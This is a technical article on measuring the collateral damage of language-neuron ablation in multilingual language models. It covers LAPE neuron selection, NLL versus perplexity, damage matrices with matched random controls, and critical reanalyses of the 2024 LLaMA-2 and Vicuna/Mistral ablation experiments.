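# Measuring collateral damage of neuron ablation in multilingual language models

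## Neurons, ablation and the measurement of collateral damage

Neuron ablation is an experimental method for finding out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher chooses some of the network's internal units, overwrites their values while the network runs, and compares its performance with that of the intact network. In multilingual language models, which predict text in many languages with one shared set of weights, researchers usually use ablation to find the units that a particular language depends on. If overwriting a few hundred units severely damages a model's Japanese but doesn't affect its French, there is some reason to call those units "Japanese neurons".

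Ablating neurons associated with Japanese usually does some damage to French as well. Researchers therefore measure both on-target damage, which is the loss on the targeted language, and off-target or collateral damage, which is the loss on any other language or on a general task such as arithmetic. The case that a set of neurons is specific to one language depends largely on the collateral damage. If removing the neurons hurts every language equally, they are important but not specific to Japanese, and an engineer who removed them to suppress Japanese would harm the other languages just as much.

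### What one neuron adds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer makes two additions. Its attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and its feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Leaving out the normalisation steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the feed-forward addition in a form that simplifies to

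$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sigma(x W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the vector $x$ into a longer list, the fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into a vector of the original length. Each entry of the longer list is one neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a Meta model trained mostly on English, and 2.29 million in the 70-billion version.

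Multiplying by $W_{\text{out}}$ gives a weighted sum of fixed output vectors, one per neuron. On each token, a neuron with output vector $v$ and activation $a$ adds $a \cdot v$ to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) calls each of these products a sub-update; a model with ten layers of 3,000 neurons makes 30,000 of them per token, only a few with high weights. Replacing the activation $a$ with another value $r$ therefore changes the stream, at that point, by exactly $(r - a)\,v$. Later layers take the altered stream as their input, so their own contributions also change, sometimes offsetting part of what was lost.

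Many recent models, the Llama family among them, use a gated version of the block. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) gives the formula:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

Here each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them. The first is the gate activation, $\text{Swish}(t) = t/(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the gate's input. It stays close to $t$ for large positive inputs and never falls below about −0.28. The second is a linear signal with no lower bound. If the gate's input is 2 and the linear signal is −1.5, the gate activation is 1.76 and the product is −2.64, so the neuron subtracts 2.64 times its output vector from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same gated neuron can add its output vector in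 one context and subtract it in another.

In the gated form, "the activation" can mean either the gate activation or the product, and most work on language neurons uses the gate activation. One reason is that a rule that selects neurons by counting positive values gets almost no information about language from the product. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the gate activation is positive on about a quarter of tokens, at a rate that varies by language, while the product is positive on almost exactly half of tokens in every language.

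The choice also affects what an ablation removes. Setting the gate to zero makes the product zero, so the neuron adds nothing. Fixing the gate at any other value $r$ freezes only one of the neuron's two factors, so the neuron still adds $r$ times the second signal, which varies from token to token.

### Why one neuron may serve several languages

Training does not require a model to give each language its own neurons. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Zhang and colleagues repeat the standard explanation, superposition, which is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions in activation space.

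Polysemantic neurons can also arise without crowding. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular features produce them too if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features, where "French" is the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "Spanish" is (0.71, −0.71). The features do not interfere, but each neuron responds to both. Zeroing the first neuron while the model processes French changes the activation vector from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), which halves the reading along the French direction and creates a false reading of −0.5 along the Spanish one. Zeroing the second neuron instead would not remove French cleanly either, because neither neuron represents only French.

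Languages may also share neurons because their words are written alike. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated two reasons why a neuron might respond to a pair of words, a common spelling or a common meaning. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found that the same word with different meanings, such as "bank", consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. The result probably carries over to pairs of languages, though this is an extrapolation. If it does, French and Spanish should share neurons partly because they share strings of letters, and Chinese and Japanese partly because they share characters.

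### Selecting neurons with LAPE

The most common rule for picking out language neurons is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced. It starts from a simple count. For each neuron and each language $k$, let $p_k$ be the share of tokens on which the gate activation exceeds zero. Dividing by the total turns these shares into proportions that sum to one, $p'_k = p_k / \sum_m p_m$, and the score is the entropy of those proportions:

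$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

Entropy is low when the proportions are concentrated in one language and highest when they are equal. Two hypothetical neurons illustrate the range for three languages.

| Neuron | Active on English tokens | Active on French tokens | Active on Japanese tokens | Proportions $p'_k$ | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 1.5% | 57% | 0.025, 0.025, 0.95 | 0.23 |
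| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 |

For neuron A the sum is 0.092 + 0.092 + 0.049 = 0.23. For neuron B it is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest score possible with three languages.

Because the formula uses only the relative sizes of a neuron's activation probabilities, a neuron active a hundred times less often than A, on 0.57% of Japanese tokens and 0.015% of the others, would also score 0.23. Tang and colleagues measure activation on 100 million Wikipedia tokens per language and select the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores. To exclude neurons that are rarely active, they assign a selected neuron to a language only if its activation probability in that language exceeds the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, that threshold was 0.515, which neuron A would exceed.

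LAPE records whether an activation is positive, but not how large it is. Whenever neuron B is active, its activation might be 0.2 on English and French but 3 on Japanese, and it would still get the maximum score.

A neuron with a low score can still be selected for several languages. In the largest LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues selected around 23,000 neurons, but their lists for seven languages add up to about 34,500 entries, so the average selected neuron is on one and a half lists. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons coincide. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B with 21 languages, some of them much more closely related. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, roughly three quarters of each language's set. Languages in non-Latin scripts had larger sets and shared little with the Latin-script ones. Ablating the Swedish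 neurons therefore also ablates most of the Danish ones, so damage to Danish follows from the overlap between the lists.

Other selection rules give different results. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, reported an overlap below 5% for every pair among six languages. They ranked neurons by how well each one's average value on a text separates the target language from all the others, and kept the thousand neurons at each end of the ranking. A neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish separates neither language well from the rest, so the rule tends to exclude shared neurons before the overlap is measured. *Sharing Matters* (2024) sorted neurons by whether they were active at all on a factual task and found that, in the upper layers, German shared about as many with Chinese as with French, which is hard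 to reconcile with a simple account in which related languages share more neurons.

Findings also appear to conflict on how sharing changes as models improve. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that, by its measure, models with stronger multilingual ability have a higher proportion of shared neurons, whereas Tang and colleagues observed that neurons in larger models tended to specialise in a single language. Both can be true, because the overlap between two lists of neurons depends on the selection rule as well as the model. The first measure covers the model's neurons in general, while Tang and colleagues' observation concerns the small fraction with the lowest LAPE scores.

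### What value goes in

After choosing the neurons, the experimenter has to replace their activations with other values. In an experiment meant to impair a model's Japanese, for example, a chosen neuron might have an average activation of 0.2 on English, 0.4 on French and 1.8 on Japanese.

| Ablation | Replacement value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a stated reference text | 0.8, for equal parts of the three languages |
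| Non-target mean | The neuron's average over all languages except the one under attack | 0.3 |

Papers need to state the reference text because the mean depends on it. With English text alone, the mean in the example would be 0.2. The choice between the rows also matters, since a replacement value can itself do harm if it lies outside what the rest of the network normally receives. Kojima and colleagues used the same operation for the opposite purpose, setting each neuron to its median value on the target language to push a model towards producing that language.

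### Perplexity and NLL change

Most of these experiments measure damage by how much worse the model becomes at predicting ordinary text. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text, is the negative log-likelihood per token, or NLL. Perplexity is its exponential, as in the definition on Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*:

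$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.2 has an NLL of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5, the same as guessing uniformly among five tokens. At a probability of 0.02, the NLL is 3.91 and the perplexity is 50.

An ablation that raises the NLL by some amount multiplies the perplexity by the exponential of that amount. An NLL change of 0.1 therefore multiplies perplexity by 1.105, which adds 0.53 for a language with a perplexity of 5 and 5.3 for one with a perplexity of 50. The geometric average probability of the correct token falls by 9.5% in both languages, but the raw perplexity difference is ten times larger in the second. Raw differences thus exaggerate damage wherever the model was already predicting badly, which in an English-heavy model often means the languages with little training data. Tang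 and colleagues report perplexity increases, while the 2026 work on distribution-aware selection reports NLL changes. A reader who has the perplexities before and after ablation can convert one to the other, since the NLL change is ln(PPL after / PPL before).

NLL change is still not fully comparable across languages, because it is an average per token and the number of tokens in a sentence depends on how the model's tokenizer splits that language. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in its Khmer translation, an NLL change of 0.1 per token means a total change of 2 for the English sentence and 6 for the Khmer one. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) discusses the alternatives. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens introduces a different distortion, because a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one. Summing the NLL over whole sentences and comparing translations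 of the same sentence avoids both problems, but requires parallel text. Comparisons within one language are unaffected, because the tokenizer splits the text the same way before and after the ablation.

### The damage matrix and excess damage

The results of an ablation experiment on several languages fit naturally in a square table, where entry D[i,j] is the loss on language j after the experimenter ablates the neurons of language i. Tang and colleagues use this layout, with a row for each ablated language and a column for each tested language. The diagonal entries are on-target damage, and all others are collateral damage. An extra column can record the loss on a general task in accuracy points, though these should not be averaged with NLL.

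Here is an invented matrix of NLL changes.

| Neurons ablated | French text | Spanish text | Japanese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The diagonal dominates, but every collateral entry is above zero, and the matrix cannot show by itself whether this has anything to do with the languages involved. Removing any few hundred neurons may cost a model something. To find out how much, the experimenter ablates random sets that match the chosen one in number and, ideally, in layer, in module and in how far the ablation moves each activation. Suppose that several such sets, averaged, give these losses:

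| Random sets matched to | French text | Spanish text | Japanese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French neurons | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Spanish neurons | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Japanese neurons | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Excess damage is D[i,j] minus the average damage of the matched random sets on the same language:

| Neurons ablated | French text | Spanish text | Japanese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
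| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Japanese | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

After the subtraction, the French and Spanish attacks still damage each other's language, by 0.16 and 0.14, as they would if the two languages shared neurons. Their damage to Japanese disappears, because ablating random neurons in the same places did as much. The −0.01 means that the Spanish neurons mattered slightly less to Japanese than random ones did. Whether such a small difference means anything depends on how much the random sets vary; if single sets ranged from 0.03 to 0.09 on Japanese, it is noise. Differences in tokenization between languages don't affect the subtraction, because it stays within one column.

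Many papers compress the matrix into one number, selectivity, which is on-target damage divided by off-target damage. One way to calculate it is to divide the sum of the diagonal by the sum of each row's average collateral entry. This gives 2.00 / 0.275, or 7.3, for the invented matrix and 1.87 / 0.145, or 12.9, for the excess version. A correction of a few hundredths almost doubles the score for the same experiment.

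Published selectivity values are even more sensitive because their denominator, average collateral damage, is smaller. On Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares neurons selected by both LAPE and the paper's own method with neurons selected only by the paper's method. Ablating the shared neurons changes on-target NLL by an average of 0.265, with a selectivity of 203. Ablating the other group causes more on-target damage, 0.295, but its selectivity is 75 because average collateral damage is 0.004 instead of 0.001.

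## The 2024 LLaMA-2 experiment: silencing one language and testing the others

The claim that researchers can switch off one language's neurons and leave the others intact comes mainly from the paper that introduced LAPE, which Tang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in August 2024. They wrote that ablating a language's neurons mostly affects that language, "with negligible effects on others". They were describing the effects on perplexity, but they also had GPT-4 grade the ablated model's answers, and there the other languages' scores fell almost half as much as the target language's.

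### The design

Tang and colleagues used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an openly released multilingual model. All were base models, which have had no instruction tuning. English makes up 89.7% of LLaMA-2's training text, and none of the other six test languages (Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese) exceeds 0.16%. BLOOM's training text is more evenly mixed, with 34% English and 18% Chinese, but it contains no Japanese, so they did not test BLOOM in Japanese.

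LAPE selected 1% of each model's neurons, around 23,000 in the largest LLaMA-2. Each ablation set the activations of only one language's neurons to zero, from 836 neurons for English to 6,154 for Spanish, so even the largest ablation zeroed less than 0.3% of the model's neurons.

Tang and colleagues measured perplexity on a million Wikipedia tokens per language, all from after September 2022, so that neither model family had seen the text in training. For the graded answers, they used only the 70-billion-parameter model and translated open-ended questions from *Vicuna*, LMSYS's 2023 announcement of a chatbot. The *Vicuna* evaluation had eight categories of ten questions each. Tang and colleagues dropped coding and mathematics, which left 70 questions per language. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10.

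They also compared LAPE with three other ways of choosing what to remove. The first used the entropy of each neuron's average activation instead of its activation probability. For the second, they trained a separate copy of the model on instructions in each language, then zeroed the weights that changed little in one or two languages and a lot in the rest. The third chose at random.

### What happened to perplexity

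In LLaMA-2 7B, ablating the neurons LAPE selected for a language caused large perplexity increases mostly in that language. Selecting neurons by average activation caused more interference between languages. For instance, removing the Indonesian neurons chosen this way damaged performance in Spanish. Selecting neurons by their weights or at random produced no clear language pattern. This is good evidence that LAPE finds neurons with some special connection to a language, because zeroing neurons in general does not produce the same language-specific damage.

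The pattern also appeared in the two larger LLaMA-2 models and in BLOOM. It is doubtful for English, because LAPE identifies so few English neurons. In a 2026 rerun on Llama-3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that ablating LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage even to English.

Tang and colleagues reported two exceptions to the diagonal. Ablating the neurons for either Chinese or Japanese also harmed performance in the other, which they attributed to the overlap between the two neuron lists. They found the second exception when they raised the selection ratio in steps from zero to 10% and ablated the French neurons at each step. French perplexity rose steeply and most other languages changed little, but Spanish also got worse.

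The heatmaps show raw increases in perplexity, so they can also understate the proportional loss in a language that the model predicts well.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment in early 2024, reported in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, but zeroed individual weights of LLaMA-2 7B instead of neurons. They found the 1% of weights that mattered most to each of six languages and excluded any that also ranked among the most or least important for the other five. The remaining weights formed that language's region. Removing the Russian region raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 in Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 in Ukrainian. Perplexity also rose in all nine other languages tested, by about 5% on average (computed from their table). Removing the Arabic or the Vietnamese region also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in English, by about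 three points from a baseline of 42.5%, although the paper describes these regions as affecting only the target language and its close relatives.

Two later papers repeated the finding with other rules for selecting neurons, again using perplexity as the measure. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) selected neurons whose activation for one language was more than two standard deviations above their average, and found that ablating them left other languages' perplexity "almost the same". *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) reported no significant impact on other languages even after removing neurons that several languages share.

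### What happened to the answers

The GPT-4 grades look quite different. The table below gives the drop in average grade from the intact model, computed from the scores that Tang and colleagues published. They did not grade answers in English.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | **1.84** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
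| French | 0.61 | **1.69** | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | **1.50** | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | **0.96** | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | **1.32** | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | **1.02** | 0.61 |

The six on-target drops average 1.39 points and the thirty off-target drops average 0.63, for a selectivity of 2.2. Every ablation hurt all five of the other languages. Each language suffered most from the loss of its own neurons, but removing a language's neurons often hurt another language more than the target language. Removing the Spanish neurons hurt French slightly more than Spanish, and removing the Japanese neurons hurt Chinese slightly more than Japanese.

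Silencing the Spanish neurons lowered the model's French scores almost as much as silencing the French neurons did. The intact model's French answers averaged 4.19. The average fell to 2.50 without the French neurons and to 2.57 without the Spanish neurons. Summed over 70 questions, the scores under the two ablations differ by five points.

The known overlap between the lists doesn't obviously explain this much damage. If a quarter of the Chinese neurons are also on the Japanese list, removing the Japanese list takes out only that quarter, yet it did 59% as much damage to Chinese as removing the whole Chinese list. Either the shared neurons are unusually important, or some neurons that LAPE assigns only to Japanese also contribute to Chinese.

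Excluding the two pairs that Tang and colleagues flagged (Chinese with Japanese, French with Spanish) lowers the average collateral loss only to 0.55. Script seems to matter beyond those two pairs. In five of the six columns, ablating any language with a similar script did more damage than ablating any language with a different script. French lost at least 1.00 when any of the other Latin-script lists was ablated, and at most 0.63 when the Chinese or Japanese list was. Indonesian is the exception, possibly because of how the intact model answered Indonesian questions.

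### Why perplexity and grades can disagree

The two tests differ in the context the model predicts from. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token from correct human-written text, so an error at one position doesn't affect the context for the next. When the model writes an answer, its errors become part of the context for later tokens. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because the 70-billion-parameter model's perplexity heatmap has the same diagonal.

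Suppose, for example, that an ablation gives the model an extra 0.5% chance, at every token, of slipping into a wrong word or another language. The average negative log-likelihood would rise by about 0.005 per token, too little to see on a heatmap, but about 63% of 200-token answers would contain at least one slip. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, though the one damaged answer they print is consistent with it. Asked in Simplified Chinese to speak as a climber on Mount Everest, the model without its Chinese neurons answered in Traditional characters, switched to English for a sentence, and put Latin syllables in the middle of Chinese words.

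The grades also reflect more than skill in the language. Even with no ablation, LLaMA-2 70B answered only 40% of the Indonesian questions in Indonesian and 60% of the Vietnamese questions in Vietnamese. In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues raised each language's neurons to their average activation for that language. The share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose to 99%, but the average grade rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. For Vietnamese, the share rose to 97% and the grade fell slightly, from 3.70 to 3.57.

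GPT-4 therefore seems to have given little weight to whether an answer was in the right language. Many of the "Indonesian" grades must be for answers in another language, probably English, which LLaMA-2 tends to fall back on. That could explain why Indonesian doesn't follow the script pattern. It also means that an ablation could stop the model from answering in Indonesian at all without lowering its grade much. Tang and colleagues report the language of the answers only for the intact and boosted models, so the share of answers that switched language after an ablation is unknown.

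### The random baseline

Removing a few thousand randomly chosen neurons changed the average grade by only about 0.005 points. Taken at face value, this suggests that the 0.63-point change was a real effect of removing the selected neurons.

The comparison with random sets is weaker than it appears because Tang and colleagues do not say how many sets they drew or whether they matched them to the selected neurons by layer. The selected neurons are very unevenly spread across layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 6,884 of the 34,527 entries on the seven language lists (20%) are for neurons in the second of 80 layers. (Tang and colleagues describe this as about 7,000 neurons, but the figure counts a neuron once for each list it is on.) Another 19% are for neurons in the last four layers. A random set spread evenly over the model would have 1.25% of its neurons in the second layer and 5%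 in the last four.

The gap can be even larger for a single language. Of the 4,980 Vietnamese neurons, 1,589 are in the second layer, while an even draw of the same size across layers would put about 62 there. BLOOM, by contrast, has hardly any language neurons near the input. The first 20 of its 30 layers hold 74 of 6,070 list entries, while an even draw would put two-thirds of its neurons there.

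The random neurons also differ from the listed ones in how often they are active. Because of LAPE's activity threshold, every neuron on a language's list in the 70-billion model is active on more than half of that language's tokens. A random neuron is usually inactive, with a gate activation only slightly below zero, so setting it to zero hardly changes anything. Ablating a random set therefore tests how well the model works without a few thousand mostly inactive neurons from its middle layers. Removing as many frequently active neurons from the second layer and the last few layers might damage the model whatever language they are associated with, and this control can't rule that out.

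The table's neuron lists for unrelated languages provide a better control, although Tang and colleagues did not use them as one. These lists have similar sizes and positions and went through the same activity threshold. The Japanese list has 1,184 neurons in the second layer and the Spanish list has 1,155. Removing the Japanese neurons worsened French by 0.50 points, and removing the Spanish ones worsened it by 1.62. If zeroing that many active neurons in those positions always worsens French by roughly 0.50, the remaining 1.12 is specific to Spanish. This is a rough estimate, since the Spanish list is 18% longer overall and French may use some of the Japanese neurons. Still, it suggests that the French–Spanish damage comes mostly from neurons the two languages share, and that a good part of the smaller losses elsewhere in the table could be general disruption.

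### What one round of grading can support

In the published table, the 42 scores for the intact model and the six language attacks each seem to rest on a single grading. Every one of them matches a sum of 70 whole-number grades divided by 70 and rounded. If they were averages over several gradings, about three in ten would not match. Four of the six scores for random ablation do not match, so the random scores may be averages over several random sets of neurons or several gradings. The table has no error bars.

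GPT-4 and similar judges often give different verdicts on the same answer when run again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions from the paper whose grading method Tang and colleagues followed. Qwen 3, one of the judges, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. In a 2024 experiment by Devine, summarised in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), only 8.4% of the answers GPT-4 ranked top kept that rank in all five trials.

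Averages are much steadier than individual scores, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The winner-or-tie outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point in 100. With 70 questions instead of 500, the average should move about 2.7 times as much, or roughly a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. That is probably a minimum, since the tasks differ and GPT-4 grading single answers in 2024 may well have been noisier. The estimate also excludes the variation that would come from asking 70 different questions.

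By that standard, the cases where another language lost more than the target are ties. French lost 0.12 more than Spanish in the attack on Spanish neurons, and Chinese lost 0.07 more than Japanese in the attack on Japanese neurons. These differences are too small for a single run to show which language lost more. A single run is enough to support the conclusion that French lost about as much as Spanish in the Spanish attack, and far more than it lost in the Japanese attack.

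The average collateral loss of 0.63 is more reliable than any single entry. The thirty drops aren't independent, because all five in a column are measured from the same intact-model grade, and if that grade were high by chance, all five would be inflated. But the random ablations barely damaged the model, so they serve as a second baseline, and their grades were almost the same as the intact model's. Chance errors in the six intact-model grades are therefore unlikely to explain why all thirty grades fell.

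Comparing one column with another is harder, because a one-point loss in Chinese may not mean the same as a one-point loss in Japanese. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges correct answers with the same content in different languages, which a consistent judge would grade alike. When GPT-4o graded them on a five-point scale, agreement between languages ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 across five tasks, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The languages also started at different grades. Japanese started at 2.86 and the lowest possible grade is 1, so it could drop by at most 1.86, while Chinese could drop by 3.30. Dividing each loss by the largest possible drop gives an average on-target loss of 50% and an average off-target loss of 22%, which is close to the ratio in the raw grades.

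## Random controls drawn from the same layers and modules

Tang and colleagues' language neurons were concentrated in a few layers of LLaMA-2, so random neurons spread over the whole model would have made a poor comparison. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew random neurons from the whole model, from one group of layers, or from only the attention or feed-forward part of that group. In one model, removing random neurons from the whole network lowered the English arithmetic score by 0.8 points, while removing random neurons from the middle layers lowered it by 6.8.

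### Selecting neurons by their effect on a layer

Zhao and colleagues call any single row or column of a weight matrix a neuron, so in their work attention blocks have neurons too. To deactivate one, they set its weights to zero. They measure its importance by how far this moves the output of its layer:

$$\text{Imp}(N \mid h) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $T(h)$ is its normal output, and $T_{\setminus N}(h)$ is its output without neuron $N$. The method runs the model on 20,000 to 180,000 web documents in a language and selects the neurons whose importance reaches a threshold on every document.

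Testing neurons one at a time would take too long, so the importance of all the neurons in a layer is calculated in parallel, using activations from the same forward pass. Removing a feed-forward neuron subtracts exactly its contribution, activation $a$ times output vector $v$, so its importance on one token is $|a| \cdot \lVert v \rVert$. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 1.5 scores 3. The same calculation applies to the value columns of an attention block.

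Query and key columns need an approximation, because they act through the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Removing column $k$ of the query matrix $Q$ takes $\Delta_k = Q_{:,k} K_{:,k}^{\top}$ out of the raw scores $QK^{\top}$, and the method measures how far the weights move:

$$\text{Imp}(k) \approx \Big\lVert \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top} - \Delta_k}{\sqrt{d}}\Big) - \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big) \Big\rVert_2$$

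This ignores what the attended tokens contain. For every kind of neuron, the measure also captures only the change in the neuron's own layer. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, which reuses the method, describes this change as a proxy for the neuron's overall impact.

Unlike LAPE, this rule selects neurons for each language separately, so a neuron that contributes heavily to every French document and every English one goes on both lists. Neurons on the lists of all six languages tested (English, German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) make up 0.02% of the model, compared with the roughly 0.13% that Zhao and colleagues deactivate for one language.

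The paper gives the number of deactivated neurons only as a share, 0.13%, and reports keeping it equal across conditions. In the published code, DAMO-NLP-SG's *multilingual_analysis*, the number is a configurable setting. It can be roughly estimated for Vicuna 7B, an LMSYS chatbot built on LLaMA-2. Each of the model's 32 layers has 11,008 feed-forward neurons and 12,288 query, key and value columns, for a total of about 745,000, so 0.13% is a little under 1,000.

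### Three groups of layers

Zhao and colleagues converted each layer's vectors into tokens and found that non-English prompts produced mostly non-English tokens in the early layers, English ones in the middle and non-English ones again at the end. They proposed that the early layers interpret the prompt, the middle layers solve the task largely in English, and the last layers generate the answer in the user's language.

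To set the boundaries, they tried several positions and removed the Chinese neurons on one side of each. They chose the positions where this hurt Chinese reading comprehension most while hardly affecting English. In Vicuna this gave 8 understanding layers, 22 task-solving layers and 2 generation layers. In an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B it gave 6, 23 and 3. The choice of boundary can change the result a lot. In Vicuna, Chinese lost 0.4 points with six understanding layers and 10.6 with eight. Because they picked the boundary using this result, the same test can't independently confirm that the early layers matter more to Chinese than to English.

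### Scores with random and language-specific neurons removed

For reasoning they used MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in each language. The scores are percentages correct.

| Neurons removed | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 13.1 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Random, all layers | 19.6 | 12.5 | 45.2 | 26.8 |
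| Random, task-solving layers | 18.4 | 12.2 | 39.2 | 24.0 |
| Random, attention in task-solving layers | 20.0 | 11.3 | 40.8 | 23.4 |
| Language-specific, task-solving layers | 7.2 | 3.4 | 38.2 | 18.4 |
| Language-specific, understanding and generation layers | 18.1 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 18.1 |
| Language-specific, everywhere except attention in task-solving layers | 19.0 | 7.8 | 46.2 | 18.3 |

In the language-specific rows, the non-English score averages each language's result after its own neurons are removed, so it shows on-target damage. The English score averages English results after the same five ablations, so it shows collateral damage. Zhao and colleagues did not report collateral damage between non-English languages, such as how removing German neurons affects French.

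For knowledge they used X-CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense with five options per question.

| Neurons removed | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 37.5 |
| Random, all layers | 57.7 | 39.6 | 61.8 | 37.4 |
| Random, task-solving layers | 56.0 | 38.7 | 60.7 | 36.3 |
| Random, feed-forward in task-solving layers | 57.5 | 39.5 | 61.0 | 37.0 |
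| Language-specific, attention in task-solving layers | 33.7 | 30.3 | 51.2 | 28.9 |
| Language-specific, feed-forward in task-solving layers | 57.5 | 37.5 | 61.2 | 35.1 |

The generation test was news summarisation, scored by word overlap with a reference summary. Ablating random neurons changed no average score by more than 0.2 points, whether the neurons came from all layers or only the generation layers. Ablating language-specific neurons in the generation layers lowered the average for other languages from 26.6 to 25.7 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 24.3 in Mistral, but did not lower the English score in either model.

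Removing language-specific neurons from all layers at once did far more damage to summaries. The average for other languages fell to 0.37 in Vicuna and 0.21 in Mistral, while removing an equal number of random neurons made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the neurons were language-specific, but they reported no English scores for this ablation, so the damage may not have been limited to the target languages.

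### What the all-layer control would have hidden

The source of the random neurons had little effect on summarisation and changed knowledge scores by at most about two points. The large difference was in Mistral's English reasoning. Removing random neurons from all layers reduced the number of problems it solved by 2 out of 250, while removing them from the task-solving layers reduced it by 17.

Compared only with random neurons drawn from all layers, the language-specific neurons in Mistral's task-solving layers would seem important to English reasoning. For each model, the next table shows the reasoning loss from removing language-specific neurons from these layers, minus the loss from each random control.

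| Reasoning score | Loss from the intact model | Excess over random neurons from all layers | Excess over random neurons from task-solving layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, English | 13.2 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Vicuna, other languages | 9.7 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Mistral, English | 7.8 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral, other languages | 7.9 | 8.4 | 5.6 |

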